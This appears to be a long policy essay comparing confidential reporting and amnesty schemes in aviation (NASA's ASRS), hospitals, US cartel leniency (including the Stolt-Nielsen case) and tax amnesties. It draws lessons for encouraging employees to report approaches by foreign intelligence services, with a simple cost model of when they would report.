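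About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same clearance in the same way. They descended to 1,800 feet too soon, but missed the high ground and landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board's official investigation, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), describes how that airline handled the incident. The airline had started a safety programme in January 1974 that let pilots report incidents anonymously and promised not to punish anyone because of a report. The crew reported their mistake. The airline contacted the Dulles tower, went over the approach with several of its pilots and reminded all its crews about minimum altitudes. It saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and nobody warned the other airlines.

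The promise not to punish had worked, since the crew reported a mistake that had nearly killed them, but their warning did not reach anyone outside the company. Witnesses told the investigators that other pilots and controllers did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and urged the FAA to give immunity to people who did.

Fear was only part of the problem. TWA had written to the FAA in July 1970 that clearances of this kind were potentially disastrous. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve confusion it had known about for several years as a contributing factor in the crash.

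### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to an earlier study of near collisions. Pilots and controllers had supplied the information for that study and believed the FAA had manipulated or left out some of it. The FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences.

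The FAA therefore turned to an "honest broker", NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to discipline pilots. NASA designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and has run it with FAA money since April 15, 1976. The FAA has acknowledged that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

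FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA handles a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form on paper or online. A separate strip holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check the report for crimes and accidents. They send accounts of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accounts of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the name still attached.
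3. For all other reports, an analyst may call the reporter with questions. In 1979, by Eisenbraun's account, about 16 per cent of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the people named in the report.
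6. NASA warns the FAA and others promptly about urgent hazards, without names, and publishes some of the reports in a searchable database.

After NASA returns the identification strip, only the reporter has proof of who wrote the report. An FAA regulation bars the agency from using these reports in enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

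ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Controllers, who sent in nearly half of the early reports but now have their own programme, filed only 266. NASA issued 36 safety alerts that month, so the great majority of reports led to no immediate warning and were useful mainly for spotting patterns.

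### What the FAA waives

The FAA may learn of a pilot's mistake from a controller or another crew. A promise not to use the pilot's own report would then be worth little, so the FAA also offers a waiver. It will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
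- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have done.

The FAA can still record a finding that the pilot broke the rules. That finding rules out another waiver for five years, so a careless pilot cannot rely on the system repeatedly.

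The ten-day limit sets a specific deadline for reporting, which the espionage laws lack, and it allows for people who do not realise at first that they have done anything wrong. The returned strip proves the date of the report.

Under *Ferguson v. NTSB*, a 1982 appeals court ruling, an act that results from a purposeful choice is not "inadvertent." Rotor & Wing International describes the case as the longtime "gold standard" for interpreting the word. A pilot who misreads an altimeter can qualify, but one who knowingly flies too low to save time cannot. The second pilot's report would still stay confidential, because NASA forwards reports with the name attached only when they describe crimes or accidents, and it asks people not to send it those.

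The original terms were more generous. Until 1979, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation once it learned of the report. Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, wanted to abolish the immunity and keep only the confidentiality. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

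Eisenbraun also records the replies. Congressman John Burton pointed out that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. The head of the airline pilots' union protested that no pilot would give detailed information "and then have the FAA build a case against him". Bond's plan would in fact have kept the reports from the FAA, but many people in aviation shared the misunderstanding, and pilots might well have stopped reporting because of it if the plan had gone ahead.

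The two sides compromised, and since then the waiver has covered only the person who files a report. Each member of a crew therefore has a reason to send in a separate account. Filers must prove that they filed, and the FAA completes its investigation either way.

### Programmes in which the airline knows the reporter

Many US airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. A committee with a member from each party reads the reports and decides which qualify. It can question the people involved and require extra training. If it accepts a report, the FAA takes no punitive action, and the airline normally agrees not to discipline the reporter. The agreement does not cover crimes or intentional disregard for safety.

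Under an ASAP, the employer and the regulator can therefore learn who reported, which NASA's system was designed to prevent. This lets them follow up with individual pilots. If pilots keep misreading a chart, NASA can warn the airline, but it no longer holds the names needed to have a particular pilot retrained. An ASAP committee can arrange that the same week. However, the pilot has to trust a manager and an FAA inspector to honour the agreement, which is easier when the union has a seat on the committee.

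An airline can send copies of its internal reports to NASA. Other airlines then receive the information without the pilot's name, while the pilot's company keeps enough detail to act on. If this arrangement had existed in October 1974, the warning about Dulles might have reached TWA.

### Protection for hospital staff

American hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about a regulator. A nurse's frank account of a mistake could help a patient's lawyer, so hospitals had good reason not to write one down. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a *privilege*, a rule that keeps certain information out of legal proceedings. A hospital can gather reports for a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal government that analyses errors from many hospitals. Lawyers generally cannot demand those reports or use them as evidence. In a criminal case, a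 judge can make an exception after reading the material in private, if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The privilege does not cover the patient's medical records, so a patient can still sue over the same mistake. The Act also bars hospitals from dismissing or otherwise penalising staff for a good-faith report intended for a patient safety organisation.

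Denmark, where health staff have a duty to report, protects those who report more directly. Its Patient Safety Act, which took effect in 2004, bars "disciplinary investigations or measures by the employing authority" against a health professional for reporting an adverse event. The same clause, which The Health Foundation quotes in English, also bars criminal penalties and action by the health regulator.

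The Danish protection has a large gap, because staff can still face sanctions that begin on other grounds, such as a patient's complaint. Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed, the national patient safety authority, explains this in its letter *Korrekt håndtering af rapporterede utilsigtede hændelser* (2018). The authority also tells regions and municipalities to keep reports out of personnel cases and not to send it reports as evidence that somebody is unfit to practise, presumably because some employers had wanted to do so.

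The clause originally protected only the person who reported, so a nurse who described a doctor's mistake was protected but the doctor was not. In October 2020 the Danish government introduced *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (Folketinget, 2020), a bill to extend the protection to health staff named in a report. The FAA, by contrast, had narrowed its own protection in 1979. Protecting colleagues makes it easier to report their mistakes, but it also protects someone who hid a mistake that another person then reports.

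For years the Danish authority both supervised health staff and ran the national database of reports. sundhed.dk's *Lovgrundlag for utilsigtede hændelser*, a page of guidance for clinicians, says that people sometimes worry about this but that "watertight" barriers separate the two. In May 2025 the database passed to the regions, a change that Løhde (2025) introduced in parliament as health minister in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*. Because the regions run the public hospitals, the reports moved from the regulator to the main employers, and neither holder is as independent as NASA.

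The protection has also come under threat. A draft bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven*, would have ended the duty to report and repealed the health law's whole chapter on patient safety. PS! (2024), the Danish Society for Patient Safety, objected that staff report every day because they can do so without sanctions. It also doubted whether local reporting systems would be lawful without the clause protecting reporters. The system survived, after what PS! (2026) describes as a fight to keep it. Protection in a statute is harder to withdraw than protection in a staff handbook, but a nurse who reported an error in 2023 relied on a clause that faced repeal a year later.

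| System | Who can learn the reporter's name | What the reporter gets | If the authorities learn of the event another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA, until it returns the strip | No use of the report in enforcement | No fine or suspension, if the waiver applies |
| Airline ASAP | The airline, the FAA and usually a union | No punitive action on an accepted report | Usually the same treatment |
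| US hospitals | Often the hospital | A report that courts rarely see, and no retaliation for making it | Lawsuits and discipline remain possible |
| Danish hospitals | A small group in the region or municipality | No sanctions because of the report | Sanctions remain possible |

### Whether protection brings in more reports

Before NASA's system existed, the FAA gave immunity to anyone who reported a near collision in the air. The policy began in 1968 and ended on December 31, 1971. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA notice that announced the change, still encouraged pilots to report, asked for their names, and said that the FAA's response would be "positive" rather than disciplinary.

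In *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, the economists McKenzie and Shughart show that reports averaged 1,620 a year under immunity and fell to 231 in 1972, after immunity ended, a drop of 86 per cent. This count has no comparison group, and they warn that such figures depend heavily on how the FAA collects them. Still, the number of actual incidents is very unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. Most of the missing reports probably concerned incidents that pilots now preferred not to mention, even though the FAA had told them in general terms that they need not worry.

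Similarly, when ASRS launched, the number of reports rose to about ten times that under the FAA's own programme. But NASA took over receiving the reports and the main aviation organisations gave their support at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the waiver.

ASRS survived the 1979 cut in immunity, which some had feared would destroy it. It was then receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, and it now receives about twice that number each month. Growth in air travel, online filing and the copies that airlines send in must explain part of the increase, but a waiver with strict limits has clearly been enough to keep people reporting.

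The reports' effect on flight safety is much harder to establish. *The Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (Francis, 2025) lists other reforms that followed the crash, including compulsory ground-proximity alarms, clearer approach procedures and better training. Any of these could account for fewer accidents. NASA cites changes in cockpit rules that drew on its reports, but accepts that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

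Evidence from Danish hospitals is less encouraging. In *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people about the effects of the 2004 Act. They found no evidence that it had improved patient safety, despite the substantial resources spent on the reporting system. Their review came only six years after the Act took effect and could easily have missed a modest improvement, but it suggests that hospitals can collect many reports without making patients safer.

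Later counts are hard to interpret. Danish staff reported 51,039 incidents in 2013 and 42,797 in 2016, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under reported* (2017). Lena Graversen, of the patient safety society, said it was impossible to tell whether incidents had become rarer. Reports to an American programme for charter operators also fell in 2025, to 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* takes the fall as a sign that safety measures are working, but the foundation plans to check that people have not just grown tired of reporting.

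An employer that hears of no foreign approaches for a year would be in the same position. It could learn more by sending its staff harmless fake recruitment messages, as many companies already do with phishing emails, and counting how many people report them. It could then work out the share of messages reported, which no hospital can do for its errors because it doesn't know how many occur. The test could not show how people respond to a threat against a parent, and an employer that faked such a threat would deserve to lose its staff's trust.

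### What carries over to foreign approaches

The case for having an outside body receive reports is at least as strong here as in aviation. Pilots would not confide in the agency that could suspend them, and an engineer may feel the same about a security team that also hunts for insider threats, as the teams at some AI companies do. A fake consultancy that contacts staff at one company will probably try its competitors, and an outside body that serves several companies could warn them all. Nobody warned the other airlines in October 1974.

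The FAA's waiver also applies when someone else reveals the violation, which matters more in espionage than in aviation because a recruiter can threaten exposure. Suppose an engineer has hidden two paid calls with a recruiter and now wants to report them. Under a rule like Denmark's, her employer could not punish her because of her report. But if the recruiter took revenge by sending in the payment records, the employer would have another source and could dismiss her, so the recruiter would keep most of the leverage. Under a rule like the FAA's, she could produce a dated receipt for her report and keep her job even then. An employer that wants to defeat blackmail therefore has to forgive the conduct itself, not just refrain from using the report against the employee.

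A receipt would help honest people in the clearance system too, by proving that they corrected an omission before officials confronted them.

The FAA's exclusions are a worse fit. Most of what an approached employee does is deliberate in the sense of the *Ferguson* ruling. The engineer who took $400 for a call meant to take the money, although she did not know who was paying. A waiver limited to inadvertent acts would exclude her and nearly everyone else who had partially complied. What the employee knew at the time remains the better test. The rule on crimes is a bigger problem. NASA passes evidence of a crime to the Justice Department with the reporter's name attached. Very few pilots' mistakes are crimes, but an employee who gives away confidential information under threat may well have committed one. Copying the aviation system exactly would therefore send some of the most frightened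 reporters to prosecutors.

Anonymity is also less useful to employees under pressure from a foreign state than to pilots. A pilot seldom needs anything from NASA after filing a report, but an employee whose brother has been visited by the police may need advice within hours on how to answer the next call. The employer may also need to change that employee's access, which it cannot do without knowing who they are.

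Removing the name from a report protects an employee approached by a foreign state less than it protects a pilot, who is one of thousands. Suppose a technology company has 4,000 employees, 60 of whom have close relatives in a particular country, and 5 of those 60 work on the product the caller asked about. A report without a name still leaves five candidates, and mentioning a brother may narrow them to one. The foreign service can narrow the list further because it knows whom it approached. Its callers could also give each target a slightly different company name, and the service could then identify who reported by seeing which name appeared in a public warning.

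This limits how freely an outside body could share what it learns. If a cover company has written to dozens of people, a warning that names the company reveals little about who reported it. But if a report describes a threat to one family, the body should probably pass on almost nothing beyond the country and the general method.

Aviation reporting is also designed for people describing honest errors. Bond complained that NASA's information was unverified, but a pilot has little to gain by inventing an incident, and one false report does little harm among thousands. A recruiter, by contrast, could coach an employee to report only the harmless part of their dealings, so that the employee gains protection and appears loyal. Kevin Mallory, who is not known to have been coached, left out the documents he had sold. A false report could also cast suspicion on an innocent colleague, and clearing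 someone can take a long time, as it did in the case of the aerospace executive.

The recipient of these reports would have to check them by going back to the employee with questions, perhaps months later. It therefore could not return the only record of the employee's name, as NASA does. It could instead withhold the name from the employer and publish the circumstances in which it would disclose the name, such as an immediate danger to a system the employee can access. Employees would then know before they called which facts could end their anonymity.

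## Cartel leniency and the economics of amnesty

The aviation rules exclude crimes, but since 1978 the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department has run a *leniency programme* for companies that committed the crime of conspiring with their competitors. A leniency programme is a published rule that reduces or waives the penalty for lawbreakers who come forward. Economists have studied the results, and the Division once tried to withdraw its promise of leniency to a company that had relied on it.

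### How a company obtains leniency

A cartel is a group of competing firms that secretly agree to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. In the United States a company that joins one risks a fine of $100 million, or twice what the cartel gained or cost its victims if that is more. Its executives risk ten years in prison. The first company to confess can escape all of this. GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement*, a 2011 audit by the Government Accountability Office for Congress, describes the process, as does Hammond (2009), in *Recent Developments Relating to the Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Program*, a speech by the Division's head of criminal enforcement:

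1. The company's lawyer asks for a *marker*, which holds the company's place at the front of the line, commonly for 30 days. The lawyer has to identify the client and the industry and say that there are signs of a crime. In limited circumstances the Division grants an anonymous marker for a very short time.
2. The company investigates itself.
3. The company admits a crime, and the Division gives it a conditional leniency letter. The letter also protects employees who admit their part and cooperate.
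4. The company hands over documents, makes witnesses available and compensates victims.
5. The Division confirms in writing that the leniency is final, typically after it has prosecuted the other members.

A company that is second to report a cartel can lose a great deal. According to Hammond's *Status Report* (2002), the first company to report a graphite electrode cartel paid no criminal fine, the second paid $32.5 million, the third $110 million and the fourth $135 million. Some of that difference must reflect the companies' size and conduct. Still, companies sometimes missed first place by less than a business day.

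The Division keeps an applicant's identity confidential unless the applicant discloses it or a court orders otherwise. The letter binds only the Antitrust Division, so other prosecutors could in theory bring charges over the same events. Hammond said that by 2009 no other prosecutor had charged a leniency applicant over conduct integral to a cartel. Christopher Cooke's court victory similarly protected him only from military prosecutors.

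### The 1993 revision

The original programme attracted about one application a year and exposed no large cartel. A company that confessed before an investigation began was eligible for amnesty, but prosecutors had a great deal of discretion over whether to grant it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fighting Cartels*. Lawyers therefore couldn't assure clients that confessing would protect them from prosecution.

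In August 1993 the U.S. Department of Justice's Antitrust Division made three changes to its corporate leniency program. Leniency became automatic for a qualifying company if no investigation had begun, and possible but not certain if one had. Every director, officer and employee who came forward with the company and cooperated would also be safe from prosecution. Under the Department's *Key Aspects of Revised U.S. Antitrust Division Corporate Leniency Program*, the Division must not already have heard about the cartel from anyone else, and the company must have taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel upon discovering it. The company also could not have been the cartel's leader or originator, which the Division reads as excluding only a single clear ringleader.

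Hammond (2010), in *The Evolution of Criminal Antitrust Enforcement Over the Last Two Decades*, credits these changes with a nearly twenty-fold rise in applications. He argues that a leniency programme needs severe penalties, a real fear of detection and enough predictability for a company to know how the authorities will treat it. The Division's officials have an interest in praising their own programme, but GAO's figures also show a large increase:

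| Fiscal years | Successful applications per year |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 9 |
| 1995–1997 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 1998–2002 | 9, 8, 9, 8, 4 |
| 2003–2005 | 16, 11, 6 |
| 2006–2010 | 9, 9, 13, 15, 4 |

The Division received an average of about 13 applications a year, including unsuccessful ones, in the six years up to 2003, with a peak of 25 in 2003, 2004 and 2005. "Nearly twenty-fold" seems to overstate the increase for a typical year, though a thirteen-fold increase would still be impressive.

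Automatic immunity alone does not easily explain the timing. The policy took effect in 1993, yet successful applications fell to between two and four a year in 1995–1997. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Detecting and Deterring Cartel Activity Through Effective Leniency Program* explains that lawyers and companies took time to trust such a novel policy. Penalties were also rising. In 1991 the average corporate fine was a little under $320,000, but in 1996 Archer Daniels Midland paid $100 million for its part in two cartels. In 1999 a Swiss vitamin executive became the first foreigner to accept a US prison term for taking part in an international cartel.

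Companies probably responded to the promise and the penalties together. GAO interviewed 15 defence lawyers who had represented 18 successful applicants, and they named avoiding prison and corporate fines as the strongest motives. A 2004 law added a smaller incentive. Cartel victims can normally sue for three times their losses, but under the law, leniency recipients who helped the victims were liable only for the damage they themselves had caused. Applications rose only from 78 in the six years before the law to 81 in the six years after. Reports of cartels that the Division had known nothing about rose from 17 to 33, but the law also raised the maximum penalties, and other countries were starting their own leniency programmes.

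The extra benefit drew in some companies that had no crime to confess. The Division or the applicants abandoned 19 of the 25 applications made in fiscal 2005, in 17 cases because there had been no criminal violation. An employer that offered good terms to people who report foreign approaches should likewise expect some reports of innocent LinkedIn messages, but reading a few dozen of them would be worthwhile if it also heard about the approaches that were not innocent.

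### Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels

A count of confessions cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many cartels stay hidden. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller modeled how cartels form and collapse, looking for a pattern over time that could distinguish better detection from more crime. He applied the model to every relevant US criminal charge from 1985 to 2005.

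Suppose, for example, that there are 100 secret cartels and the authorities find 10 a year. A new leniency programme raises this to 16 in the first year. If the greater risk of being caught then discourages new cartels until only 50 remain, the authorities will find 8 a year at the same detection rate. That is fewer than before the programme, even though each cartel is more likely to be caught. A programme that caught more cartels without deterring any would not produce this later fall.

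Miller found that US cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 revision of the leniency programme and then fell, which is consistent with the programme both exposing existing cartels and deterring new ones. But discoveries could also have fallen because cartels learned to hide better, and one country's history provides no comparison group.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because the researcher can see every agreement. Volunteers typically play competing firms and decide whether to collude, what price to charge and whether to report each other. With a leniency rule, they generally form fewer cartels and report more of them, and prices are lower on average. But in some studies, the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

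One experiment varied the size of the fine and the chance that the authorities would detect a cartel unaided, with and without leniency. When the first volunteer to report got immunity, a high fine strongly deterred collusion even if the chance of outside detection was zero, because the volunteers feared that others would report them. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered more. Volunteers playing for small sums have much less at stake than executives facing prison, but the result helps explain why a cartel can break up before any investigator has heard of it.

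Later work is more mixed. Studies of the European Union's 1996 programme have found little or no effect, though at least one used data that mostly predate an important revision in 2002. Zhou and Gartner, in *Delays in Leniency Application*, examined European Commission decisions over 16 years and found that members often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed. Such applicants help prosecutors punish a cartel that has already ended. Some economists have estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of US applications arrived after the Division had opened an investigation. GAO's figures suggest a lower share, at least for the later years, since 33 of the 56 successful applicants in 2005–2010 reported something new.

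Leniency may also replace other detective work. GAO found that the number of criminal cartel cases the Division filed without help from a leniency applicant fell from 157 in fiscal 1998–2003 to 44 in 2005–2010. Officials attributed much of the overall fall in cases to a decision to pursue fewer, larger cartels. But if investigators come to rely on confessions and stop looking for cartels themselves, the fear of detection that produces the confessions will fade.

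By April 2022, the number of companies coming forward had been falling for several years (Fishman 2022, *U.S. Department of Justice Antitrust Division updates its Leniency Program*). That month the Justice Department's Antitrust Division changed its leniency policy for the first time since 1993 (Price and Burnham 2022, *Antitrust Division Updates*). It rewrote its guidance in plainer English and put the policy in the Justice Manual, which anyone can read online. It also began requiring applicants to report "promptly" on discovering the illegal activity (*DOJ Antitrust Division Updates Leniency Policy, Highlighting Prompt Reporting Requirement*). The clearer guidance should make people more willing to apply. But the new condition could discourage a company that has already hesitated for three months, since it has one more reason to fear that the Division will turn it away.

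### The Stolt-Nielsen case

In 1998 Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping company that carried bulk liquids in parcel tankers, began dividing up customers with two rivals, Odfjell of Norway and Jo Tankers of the Netherlands. According to *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007), somebody left a memo on the desk of the company's general counsel, Paul O'Brien, in early 2002. It weighed up competing with Odfjell and concluded that "continued coop is preferable." O'Brien took his concerns to the chairman, Samuel Cooperman, resigned on March 1, and in June sued the company, alleging continuing crimes.

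The company responded to his warning with a strict new antitrust policy, which it also told its competitors about, and compulsory seminars around the world. By the end of July, 134 employees had signed a promise to comply. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported on O'Brien's lawsuit, and the Division opened an investigation. Stolt-Nielsen's lawyer, John Nannes, a former senior Division official, asked whether leniency was still available. An official told him it would not be if the company had fired O'Brien for exposing real violations. Nannes replied that O'Brien had left voluntarily.

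The Division gave the company a marker on December 17. Richard Wingfield, the executive who had run the conspiracy since 2001, explained to Nannes how it worked. He handed over his journals and, with a former colleague's help, found a combined list of the customers the firms had divided among themselves. On January 15, 2003, the Division and the company signed an agreement that the Division had drafted. The Division promised not to prosecute the company, or any officers and employees who cooperated truthfully, for anything they had done in connection with the cartel before that date. The company stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part in the cartel "upon discovery", but the agreement did not include the date of that discovery.

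Less than three months later, on April 8, the Division suspended the agreement. It said it had evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had continued to collude until at least the second half of 2002. By then the Division had spoken to only one person from the rival firms, Hugo Finlay of Jo Tankers, and had not spoken to Wingfield or Cooperman. Officers arrested Wingfield in June, and the Division formally revoked the leniency in March 2004.

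The company and Wingfield had gone to court a few weeks before the formal revocation. In January 2005, Savage (2005) found in *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States* that they had kept their side of the agreement, and barred the Division from withdrawing its promise. The Division appealed, and Ambro (2006) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States* that judges had no authority to block the indictment in advance. The company could rely on its agreement only after prosecutors had charged it. In September 2006, a grand jury indicted Stolt-Nielsen, Cooperman and Wingfield.

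Judge Bruce Kauffman heard the evidence in June 2007 and dismissed the indictment on November 29. He read "prompt and effective action" as requiring a diligent effort, which the company had made, and not an instant end to every improper contact. He resolved any ambiguity in the agreement against the Division because the Division had written it. He also found no credible evidence that the company had colluded after March 2002, and concluded that the three contracts the Division cited as proof were examples of fierce competition.

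Kauffman was particularly troubled by the witnesses. Those from rival firms had testified in return for immunity or shorter sentences, and Stolt-Nielsen had helped put some of their colleagues in prison. One of Stolt-Nielsen's own managers first told the Division that the conspiracy ended in March 2002, then changed his account after the Division threatened to revoke his personal immunity. The Division had used Stolt-Nielsen's evidence to obtain $62 million in fines and several prison terms. In Kauffman's view, the Division had received what it bargained for, then used the people it had convicted against the company that reported them.

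The Division had reason to worry that a company had confessed in January while still rigging bids. That would be an abuse of the programme, and prosecutors could hardly ignore evidence of it. But they could have asked Wingfield for his account before suspending the agreement, or specified in the agreement the date that mattered to them.

The Justice Department did not appeal. Its *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007) notes that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company the Division had ever tried to remove from the programme. The Division signed more than 100 conditional letters between 1993 and early 2009, so it had revoked fewer than one in a hundred. Even so, Flack and Segura (2009) thought the case had damaged the programme's reputation and might have driven companies away.

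GAO's figures show no clear sign of a chilling effect. The Division still received 25 applications in each of fiscal 2004 and 2005, just after the suspension and the revocation. Successful applications fell to 6 in 2005 but recovered to 15 in 2009. However, the 2004 law on damages came in at the same time and could have hidden an effect.

Applicants learned that a written promise might be enforceable but that enforcing it could take years. Stolt-Nielsen waited more than four and a half years from the suspension to the final ruling, and Wingfield spent most of that time under threat of prison. Neither he nor Cooperman had his own lawyer when he gave up incriminating information. Anyone in their position would now want their own lawyer and an agreement that specified exactly when the wrongdoing had to stop.

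In November 2008 the Division rewrote its model letters. Applicants now agree to bear the burden of proving their eligibility and not to ask a court to review a revocation until prosecutors have charged them. In return, the Division promises to warn a company's lawyers and meet them before it decides to revoke. Hammond said that the new letters only clarified existing policy. *DOJ Antitrust Divisions Revised Leniency Program Further Restricts Corporate Options* (Behre, Barcella and colleagues, 2009) describes them as a direct response to the Division's defeat. Both descriptions are partly true, but apart from the promised warning, the new letter would probably make an applicant feel less secure than the old one.

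### Amnesties that come round again

The cartel programme is always open, so a company gains nothing by waiting for better terms and may lose its place. Governments usually offer tax amnesties for only a few months, during which people who owe tax can pay it without the usual penalties. Many US states have done this since the 1980s, several more than once. Each amnesty brings in money quickly, which tempts governments to offer another.

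Taxpayers who expect an amnesty can gain by delaying payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone owes $10,000 and expects an amnesty in two years that will waive both interest and penalties. If she can earn 5 per cent a year on the money, she will make about $1,000 by waiting. Suppose also that she has a 4 per cent chance of being audited before the amnesty, in which case she would owe a $5,000 penalty on top of the interest. On average she gains 0.96 × $1,000 − 0.04 × $5,000, or $760, by not paying now. If the amnesty waived the penalty but still charged interest, she would lose by waiting.

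It is hard to measure how many people wait for the next amnesty, because someone who joins a second one may have only just decided to be honest. But the incentive to wait is clear enough for an employer to avoid creating it. A company that declares a one-month amnesty for undisclosed foreign contacts after every spying scandal would give its staff a reason to stay silent until the next scandal. If it wants to run a campaign, it can use the month to publicise the terms it offers all year. People who report late should also get somewhat worse terms than those who report early, just as taxpayers who pay late owe interest.

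### When an employee will report

The earlier model called the cost of coming forward *R*. This version splits that cost into what the employee will certainly lose and what they lose only if the promise fails. An employee reports if

*qL* + *c* < *pF* + *e*

The left side is the expected loss from reporting. Here *q* is the chance that the promise fails (in the comply-first calculation it was the chance of getting caught), *L* is what the employee loses if it does, and *c* covers the certain burdens of reporting, such as interviews, embarrassment and a period away from sensitive work. The right side is the expected loss from silence, where *p* is the chance that somebody discovers the contact, *F* is the resulting penalty, and *e* is the expected harm from the foreign state's continued pressure.

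If, for illustration, *L* = 100, *c* = 10, *p* = 0.1, *F* = 200 and *e* = 5, the expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 200 + 5 = 25. An employee who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will break its promise expects to lose 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 40 by reporting, and so stays silent. They will report only if they put that chance below 15 per cent. A loyal employee may therefore stay silent even if the company fully intends to keep its promise, because the decision depends on how likely the employee thinks the company is to break it.

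Doubling the chance of discovery to 0.2 raises the cost of silence to 45. The employee now reports even at *q* = 0.3, and at any other *q* below 0.35. More detection therefore makes up for a less trusted promise, which fits Hammond's view that leniency needs fear of detection. But an employer has to be careful how it creates that fear. If it starts reading private messages, staff may decide that its security team is looking for people to dismiss. If *q* rose to 0.5 as a result, reporting would cost 60 and silence 45, so the employee would again stay silent.

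Harsher penalties are riskier still, because a broken promise usually exposes the reporter to the same penalties. In the example, *L* is half of *F*. Suppose the company doubles *F* to 400 and *L* rises with it to 200. The expected loss from silence is now 45, but at *q* = 0.3 the expected loss from reporting is 70, so the gap has grown from 15 to 25. Harsher penalties encourage reporting only if *qL* grows more slowly than *pF*, so employees have to trust the promise before harsher penalties can help.

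For an employee with relatives abroad, the left side needs another term, *rH*, where *r* is the chance that the foreign state learns of the report and *H* is the harm it would then do to the family. If *r* is 0.05 and *H* is 500, again only for illustration, this term adds 25 to the expected harm from reporting.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Employee reports if *q* is below |
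|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100*q* + 10 | 25 | 0.15 |
| Chance of discovery doubled | 100*q* + 10 | 45 | 0.35 |
| Certain cost of reporting removed | 100*q* | 25 | 0.25 |
| Report endangers relatives | 100*q* + 35 | 25 | Never |
| Report endangers relatives, chance of discovery doubled | 100*q* + 35 | 45 | 0.10 |
| Report endangers relatives, chance of a leak cut to 0.01 | 100*q* + 15 | 25 | 0.10 |

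In the fourth row, even a perfect promise about the employee's job does not get them to report. The last two rows have the same threshold for very different reasons. More surveillance makes silence so risky that the employee accepts the danger to their family, while better secrecy reduces that danger. An employer that cares about its staff should prefer better secrecy. Silence can be dangerous for relatives too, since the foreign state may demand more each month. If *e* rose from 5 to 40, the loss from silence would be 60, and the employee in the fourth row would report for any *q* below 0.25.

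Nobody can measure most of these quantities for a real person, and people under threat don't make this kind of calculation. Some would report even if it would harm them badly, because they feel they owe it to their colleagues. The model is mainly useful for identifying the fear that each promise addresses.

### A lone employee has nobody to race

Hammond describes an emergency meeting of a five-member cartel at which one member does not show up. He may have missed his plane or he may be talking to prosecutors, and the other four cannot safely wait to find out which.

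In the same model, this fear more than doubles the expected cost of silence. If the chance of outside discovery is again 10 per cent and each of the other four members has a 5 per cent chance of confessing, the chance that a silent member escapes is 0.9 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.73. The chance of discovery therefore rises from 0.10 to about 0.27, and the expected cost of silence rises from 25 to about 58. The member would then report even if the promise had a nearly 50 per cent chance of failing. Most of the risk of discovery comes from the leniency rule itself, and it grows as members become more afraid of one another and so more likely to confess.

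An engineer who has answered a recruiter's questions usually has no such partner. The recruiter knows everything but would lose a source by exposing her, and works for a government that would gain nothing from American leniency. Her *p* stays near 0.10 however generous the company's offer is. The experiment with zero outside detection worked because the volunteers distrusted each other, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in her case.

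Antitrust itself shows signs of this limit. The Division told GAO that leniency is more common in international cartels because their members have weaker personal ties than those in domestic ones. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy For Individuals* is a separate policy for people who come forward on their own, yet companies still file the vast majority of applications. A company can hire lawyers to assess its chances and spread the cost among its shareholders, much as it can when it discloses its own export violations. A single employee has less money and more to fear from a mistake.

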